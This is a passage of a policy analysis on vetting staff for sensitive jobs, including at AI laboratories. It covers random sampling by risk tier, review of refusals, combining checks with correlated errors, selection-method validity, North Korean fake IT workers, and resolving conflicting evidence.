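An organisation can manually review at least a random sample of people in every risk tier. For example, an organisation with 90,000 people in low-risk jobs, 9,000 in moderate-risk jobs and 1,000 in high-risk jobs might review 1 percent of the first group, 20 percent of the second and everyone in the third.

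| Tier | People | Share reviewed | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90,000 | 1% | 900 |
| Moderate | 9,000 | 20% | 1,800 |
| High | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **3.7%** | **3,700** |

At $500 each, these reviews would cost $1.85 million, compared with $50 million for reviewing everyone. Nobody could count on avoiding review by staying in a low tier. The organisation would also learn something about *m*, which it needs to set its tiers sensibly. The low-tier sample would reveal a widespread fault in the software but, like any 1 percent audit, would probably miss a handful of dangerous people.

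The selection has to be random. If managers choose whom to review, they may pick people they already distrust, and the organisation will learn little about everyone else. Reviewers should not treat selection as a sign of suspicion, and the organisation should tell staff in advance that random reviews happen.

### Burdens on foreign-born staff

Reviewing sensitive positions more deeply puts an extra burden on people who have family abroad or have lived there, including many who work in AI. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. About 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, earned their first degree in China.

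Restricting access by nationality instead of vetting individuals can be a blunt measure. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those inside the United States, access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide and barred its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after about two weeks of negotiation.

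Just Security argues that a person's contacts and conduct should count for more than their nationality. It takes this approach from US arms export rules, which in some cases allow companies to screen foreign employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These contacts include regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with a country's nationals.

In practice, that test may differ little from a test of nationality. A researcher who phones her parents in Shanghai every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. Software that counted foreign calls or trips would flag her and most colleagues with families in China. A reviewer can ask whether anyone has approached her relatives or put pressure on her, and consider how openly she answers. These questions are legitimate because foreign governments sometimes pressure people through their relatives, but having parents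 abroad isn't evidence of disloyalty.

Nationality would still decide some cases. No general exception lets Chinese nationals see controlled commercial technology without a licence. Each licence application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. For military technical data, US policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals altogether. Just Security expects laboratories to keep these employees out of tasks designed to produce weapons-related answers, such as some biological tests, while letting them use models for other work.

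An unreliable test has a higher *f* in the formula. If reviewers wrongly refuse 2 percent of foreign-born staff instead of 0.2 percent, the right-hand side rises from $700 to $2,500, and the threshold rises from $1.4 million to $5 million. The threshold rises because the reviews are doing more harm, and the laboratory should respond by making them more accurate, not by exempting foreign-born staff.

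The laboratory could start by asking everyone with the same access the same questions, including Americans who have foreign business partners or large debts. It should also record how often it refuses or delays people from different backgrounds, and how often a second reviewer disagrees. A difference between groups would show the laboratory which decisions to re-examine, though it wouldn't prove bias, because the groups' circumstances may differ.

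### Reviewing every refusal

A person should review every adverse decision, whatever the tier, because a wrongful refusal can do serious harm even when the job itself can't. In this case, the main benefit of a review is preventing *H* and not *L*. Let *k* be the share of refusals that a review rightly reverses, and *g* the share that it wrongly reverses, letting in someone with a real problem. The review pays when:

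*k* × *H* > *c* + *g* × *L*

Suppose again that a review costs $500 and a wrongful refusal does $100,000 of harm. In a low-risk job, where a hidden problem would cost $100,000, suppose the review wrongly reverses one refusal in 1,000. The expected cost of each review is then $600, made up of $500 for the review itself and $100 for the risk of a wrong reversal. The review is worth doing if it rightly reverses more than 0.6 percent of refusals. The Pentagon's hearings office rejected almost 9 percent of draft statements of reasons as inaccurate, and Michigan reversed 44 percent of the fraud findings that had gone through an investigator. Both figures suggest that reviews could easily exceed 0.6 percent, though neither measures wrongful refusals of clearances.

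For the most sensitive positions, the same formula shows the danger of reversing refusals too easily. If a hidden problem would cost $50 million and the review wrongly reversed one refusal in 1,000, it would have to rightly reverse more than half of all refusals to pay for itself. A reviewer who reversed refusals only on firm proof, such as fingerprints showing that an arrest record belonged to someone else, would make far fewer mistakes. If that reviewer wrongly reversed only one refusal in 100,000, the review would pay for itself by rightly reversing more than 1 percent.

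A refused applicant for a top-tier job should therefore get just as thorough a review, but the reviewer should need stronger evidence to change the outcome. Someone other than the original adjudicator should do the review, with access to the underlying records and the applicant's reply. A laboratory that receives only a recommendation from the government can't do this itself, so the government office that holds the file would have to.

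## Combining assessment methods whose errors differ

A second method of assessment helps most when it can find the problems that the first one misses. Even a careful reviewer can't find a problem that left no trace in the file, such as a debt that an engineer owes to an illegal bookmaker. But a colleague might have heard her mention the debt, or she might struggle in an interview to explain where her salary goes.

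### How much a second check helps

Suppose two checks each miss 20 percent of people with a disqualifying problem, and the organisation investigates anyone either check flags. A person with such a problem then goes unnoticed only if both checks miss them. If the checks' misses are independent, this happens to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of these people.

In practice, a case that gets past one check is often more likely to get past another. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the two miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between the misses. It is 0 when a miss by one check says nothing about the other, and 1 when both checks miss exactly the same people. The share of problems that both miss is:

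*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If two checks each miss 20 of every 100 people with a problem, and their misses are unrelated, the second check finds 16 of the 20 people the first one missed. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second check finds only 8 of them, and 12 percent of people with a problem get past both checks (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12).

A weaker second check can catch more of the problems the first check misses than a better one whose errors overlap with the first's. If the first check misses 20 percent of problems, the second misses 40 percent, and their misses are unrelated, the two together miss 8 percent.

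Acting on a flag from either check also produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people and these errors are unrelated, the two together wrongly flag 1 − 0.99², or about 2 percent. The table applies these rates to the earlier example of 100,000 staff, 10 of whom are threats.

| Who gets flagged | Threats flagged, on average | Other staff flagged |
|---|---|---|
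| Anyone the first check flags | 8 | 1,000 |
| Anyone either check flags, errors unrelated | 9.6 | 1,990 |
| Anyone either check flags, errors correlated at 0.5 | 8.8 | 1,495 |
| Only people both checks flag, errors unrelated | 6.4 | 10 |
| Only people both checks flag, errors correlated at 0.5 | 7.2 | 505 |

Requiring both checks to agree almost eliminates false alarms when the errors are unrelated, but it lets more than a third of the threats through. An organisation could let a reviewer open the file after one flag, but require confirmation from a separate source before dismissing someone.

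### What each method can find

Six methods cover most of what an employer can learn about someone. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. An integrity test is a questionnaire about honesty and attitudes toward rules.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Record checks** | Arrests, court cases, reported debts | Anything that nobody recorded, or that is on file under another name |
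| **Structured interviews** | Reasons for past conduct, gaps in an account | Lies that fit the known facts |
| **References** | Behaviour in earlier jobs or at home | Problems that referees don't know about or prefer not to mention |
| **Integrity and personality tests** | Attitudes to rules, general habits such as carelessness | A particular debt, contact or plan, and traits that applicants hide with flattering answers |
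| **Reports from colleagues** | Changes in mood, spending or conduct | Private behaviour, and problems that colleagues keep to themselves |
| **Activity monitoring** | Rule-breaking on work systems | Conduct away from the computer, and misuse that looks like normal work |

In a RUSI article, Martin argues for combining the last two. Software can be quite good at detecting clear breaches of rules, such as copying sensitive data, but people in many jobs spend little time on a computer. Colleagues see some of what the software can't, and they know how a person normally behaves. Lang argues that this knowledge lets them interpret ambiguous signs better than current software can.

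Colleagues still need to know which signs matter, but they have little evidence to guide them. Martin writes that some guides list many warning signs that seem to rest on "little more than guesswork". Luckey and colleagues found that most behavioural approaches have little or no baseline data, so nobody knows how often harmless employees show the same signs.

A method that measures something different may still not be worth adding. A polygraph measures something that no record check does, but the National Research Council calculated that it would flag many loyal employees. An employer may also already have a suitable second method that it uses only for some jobs. US agencies reserve routine interviews for the higher tiers, so a clean result for many low-tier staff means little more than that their records are clean.

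### How well the methods predict

Psychologists rate a hiring method by its validity, the correlation between people's scores and their performance at work. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compiles current estimates from earlier meta-analyses. The last column below converts each estimate into a percentage, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. Chance alone would give 50 percent.

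| Method | Average validity | Validity in the weakest tenth of settings | Above-average scorers who are above-average performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Structured interview** | 0.42 | Below 0.18 | 64% |
| **Life-history questionnaire** | 0.38 | Below 0.26 | 62% |
| **Integrity test** | 0.31 | Below 0.05 | 60% |
| **Conscientiousness test** | 0.21 | Below 0.02 | 57% |
| **Unstructured interview** | 0.19 | Below −0.01 | 56% |

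The life-history questionnaire is the kind scored using data on how people who gave each answer later performed. Sackett and colleagues give no figures for record checks, references, reports from colleagues or activity monitoring.

None of these methods is very accurate alone, and results vary widely around the averages. A structured interview may do much better or much worse than its average of 0.42, depending on how carefully it is designed. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer might prefer the life-history questionnaire, which has a slightly lower average but a better worst case.

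Validity rose to 0.61 when Sackett and colleagues combined structured interviews, life-history questionnaires, integrity tests, conscientiousness tests, cognitive ability tests and questions about how to handle situations at work. By the same conversion, about 71 percent of people who score above average would also perform above average.

Not every method contributed to that gain. In the best-fitting combination, structured interviews had a weight of 0.39 and integrity tests 0.28, but conscientiousness tests had a weight of −0.04. A conscientiousness test provides some information when used alone but adds almost nothing to the other five methods, probably because it overlaps with the integrity test.

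Leaving out an overlapping method can also make selection fairer. Berry, Lievens and colleagues found in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* that dropping cognitive ability tests generally reduced validity little or not at all and substantially lessened the disadvantage to Black applicants.

**Researchers still dispute these estimates.** Employers can measure performance only among the people they hired, whose scores vary less than those of all applicants, which makes a method look weaker than it is. Statisticians can correct for the narrower range, but Sackett's team argued that earlier researchers had corrected far too much. In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* (2025), Bobko, Roth and colleagues replied that the new ranking is misleading because Sackett's team corrected the estimates for some methods and not others. They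 also objected to comparing a method, such as an interview, with a trait, such as cognitive ability. Sackett's team answered both criticisms in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* (2025).

The dispute matters less for vetting than for ordinary hiring. The older estimates were 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones, so the older and newer estimates both favour structured interviews.

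A bigger problem for vetting is that these figures concern overall job performance. Some of the performance ratings may have taken misconduct into account, but Sackett and colleagues say studies often don't report what the ratings covered. In *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, Hough and Oswald stress the importance of matching what a test measures to the outcome it is meant to predict. A capable, hard-working spy could receive a high and accurate score on a test of job performance.

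Researchers can check integrity tests against common misconduct, such as petty theft or unexplained absence, but not against espionage, because there are too few known spies. Even for ordinary misconduct, a result from existing staff may not hold for applicants, who have more reason to give flattering answers. About 80 percent of the studies behind the validity estimates tested existing staff.

Since an agency can't look up which methods catch spies, it can choose methods that rely on different evidence and then test them on planted cases.

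### Clean checks on stolen identities

North Korea has placed thousands of remote IT workers in Western companies under false identities, and their salaries help fund its weapons programmes. In 2024, one of them got a job at KnowBe4, which sells security training. *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) describes how the company's checks failed.

KnowBe4 ran a background check, contacted references and held four video interviews. The background check came back clean because the worker had stolen a real American's identity, and the result may have been accurate about that American. At the time, such checks focused mainly on past crimes, according to KnowBe4's *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere*.

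The interviews should have been a different kind of check, but the interviewers confirmed only that the candidate looked like the photograph the candidate had supplied with the application. None of the company's checks established that the person on the screen was the person in the records, so three methods that appear separate in the table above failed together.

A shared blind spot like this limits what any number of similar checks can achieve. Suppose each check misses 20 percent of problem cases, including 10 percent that no check of this kind can detect. If the other misses are independent, two checks together miss about 11.1 percent and three miss about 10.1 percent, but adding more checks would never bring the figure below 10 percent.

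Activity monitoring exposed the worker because it didn't depend on the identity the worker had presented. Soon after the company's laptop arrived, security software detected malware on it. Staff contacted the new hire, who gave an explanation, said they couldn't take a call and then stopped responding. Staff isolated the laptop about 25 minutes after the first alerts. KnowBe4 reports that it lost no data, partly because new employees start with restricted access and can't reach its live systems.

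Monitoring also caught a supposedly US-based systems administrator at Amazon, through a slight delay in the worker's keystrokes (Underhill, 2025, *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues*). But Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, said the company would not have found such workers if it hadn't been looking for them. By then, Amazon had blocked more than 1,800 attempts by North Koreans to get jobs there since April 2024 (HR Grapevine, 2025, *Amazon warns HR as job applications from North Korean imposters surge*).

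These two successes don't show how often monitoring works, because companies can describe only the workers they found. The KnowBe4 worker also did something conspicuous almost immediately. Someone who quietly did the job might have lasted much longer, and many did:

- One scheme used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. It brought in more than $5 million.
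- A Maryland man let North Koreans work under his own name. Thirteen companies paid him more than $970,000 between 2021 and 2024, as The Record's *Maryland man sentenced for N. Korea IT worker scheme* reported, and some of the work was for US government agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration.
- In September 2026, federal officers searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, also reports charges against two Americans accused of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies.

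The Maryland case is harder to detect than identity theft because the identity's real owner was cooperating. Besides checking that the identity was genuine, the employers needed to know who was doing the work throughout the job.

The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) warns that no single indicator can reliably identify these workers. It recommends "identity in depth", meaning several layers of checks and access controls that continue throughout employment. Managers and personnel, IT and security staff should combine what they know, because signs that look innocent to each of them may look suspicious together.

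The FBI also warns of an unusually high risk of false alarms, since much of what these workers do looks like legitimate remote work. Filtering applicants by name is unreliable and can turn away qualified people and harm victims of identity theft. The FBI therefore advises companies to have people review the flags properly and to adjust the checks based on what they find.

### Checks that only look independent

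Two methods can also fail together because one has influenced the other. *Revisiting Interview–Cognitive Ability Relationships* (Berry, Sackett and Landers, 2007) compared interview ratings with cognitive test scores in 78 groups, with a total of about 20,000 job applicants, college applicants and employees.

| Had interviewers seen the test scores? | Groups | Correlation between interview and test |
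|---|---|---|
| **Definitely** | 6 | 0.44 |
| **Plausibly** | 7 | 0.32 |
| **Unlikely** | 65 | 0.22 |

We would expect some correlation between interview ratings and test scores, because an interviewer can get an impression of how well someone reasons. But the correlation was twice as high when interviewers had definitely seen the scores, so they may have been repeating the test results. An employer could then mistake the closer agreement for a sign that the two methods confirm each other.

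The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. Results in the six groups ranged from 0.04 to 0.65 before correction, and the highest came from a large study published in 1946. At least five of the six also used loosely structured interviews, which leave more room for an interviewer's prior impressions. Still, the pattern fits the experiments on anchoring, and the problem is easy to prevent. The interviewer should record a rating before seeing any score, as with blind second readers.

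But an interviewer needs to know about the engineer's debt to ask about it. The agency can give the interviewer the facts, such as the amount and date of the debt, without the software's assessment of them. The interviewer will then form their own rating, though it won't be fully independent of the software's, because an error in the facts would affect both.

Shared data is harder to notice. An employer might buy a financial risk score and a general trustworthiness score from different companies without realising that both use the same credit bureau. Neither would reveal a debt to an illegal bookmaker. If the bureau had attached a stranger's debts to the engineer's file, both would flag her, and a reviewer might think two sources had confirmed the problem.

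References can have the same weakness. An applicant who chooses all the referees controls much of what the employer hears from them, so the references may add little to the application form. When KnowBe4 reviewed its own mistakes, it advised other companies not to rely only on emailed references.

An organisation should trace each method back to its original evidence and count methods with the same source as one. It can also measure how often two methods miss the same cases by running both on planted cases with known problems. Suppose each method misses 20 cases out of 100. If the misses are unrelated, about four cases should get past both. If 12 do, the correlation between the misses is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5, and the second method catches only 8 of the 20 cases the first missed, instead of the 16 its miss rate would suggest.

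### When the methods disagree

Methods that miss different things will sometimes disagree, so the organisation needs to decide in advance how to handle disagreements. Averaging the results is easiest, but it can be dangerous. Suppose five methods each rate the engineer's risk from 0 to 100. Four give her 10, but the fifth gives her 90 because a colleague has reported that she asked for money in return for design files. Her average is 26, far below the score of 70 at which the company in the earlier example reviews someone.

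Formulas often combine evidence better than people do, but a good formula accounts for what each method could have found, which simple averaging does not. A clean credit report, for example, is almost no evidence about whether the engineer offered to sell files, so a good formula would give it little weight on that question.

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean result should count. Suppose a colleague reports that the engineer has a gambling debt, and similar reports have proved correct one time in five. A check then comes back clean. The odds that she has the debt change by this ratio:

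chance of a clean result if she has the debt / chance of a clean result if she doesn't

If the debt is to a bank, the check might miss it 20 percent of the time and come back clean for 99 percent of people without such a debt. The ratio is 0.20 / 0.99, or about 0.2, so a clean result lowers the probability that the report is right from 20 percent to about 5 percent. If the debt is to an illegal bookmaker, the check might miss it 95 percent of the time. The ratio is then about 0.96, and a clean result lowers the probability only from 20 to about 19 percent.

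When two methods disagree, the organisation should therefore first ask whether the one that found no problem could have detected the problem the other flagged. If it couldn't, the results don't really conflict, and the organisation should investigate the warning as if the clean result didn't exist.

The next step is to gather evidence that could resolve the disagreement, since running the same checks again would mostly repeat the same errors. If a record shows an arrest that the engineer denies, fingerprints could settle the question. If a colleague reports a debt that no record shows, an investigator could ask the engineer about it and speak to someone else who would know. She should have a chance to explain before anyone makes a lasting decision, because colleagues can be mistaken or malicious.

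An odd working pattern or an inconsistent address means little on its own, but several such signs together can justify a closer look, as the FBI advises. The signs should come from separate sources, since three alerts about the same inconsistent address count as one sign. One serious, specific warning should trigger a review, whatever the other methods found.

If the new evidence doesn't settle the matter, someone who produced neither of the conflicting results should decide. Martin suggests in a RUSI article that a working group combine the evidence, because the relevant data usually sits with several departments, such as personnel, cyber security, audit and legal. Each department should write down its own finding before the group meets, or the first confident speaker may influence the rest. The group should also record its reasons when it sets a serious warning aside.

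**Meanwhile, the organisation can limit what the person can do.** The limit should match the warning. A laboratory that was unsure about the engineer could stop her from copying model weights instead of suspending her. As with preliminary approvals, the laboratory should first restrict any access that would let her do harm quickly.

Temporary limits can easily become permanent when nobody has to decide the case, as in the earlier complaint that unresolved alerts kept contractors' staff out of new positions. Each limit should have an end date, and a named person should have to give a reason for extending it. People may also report concerns more readily if they expect a measured response. Some of Jack Teixeira's supervisors held back what they knew because they feared an overreaction. A rule that began with a few questions and a narrow restriction would have given them less reason to expect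 one.
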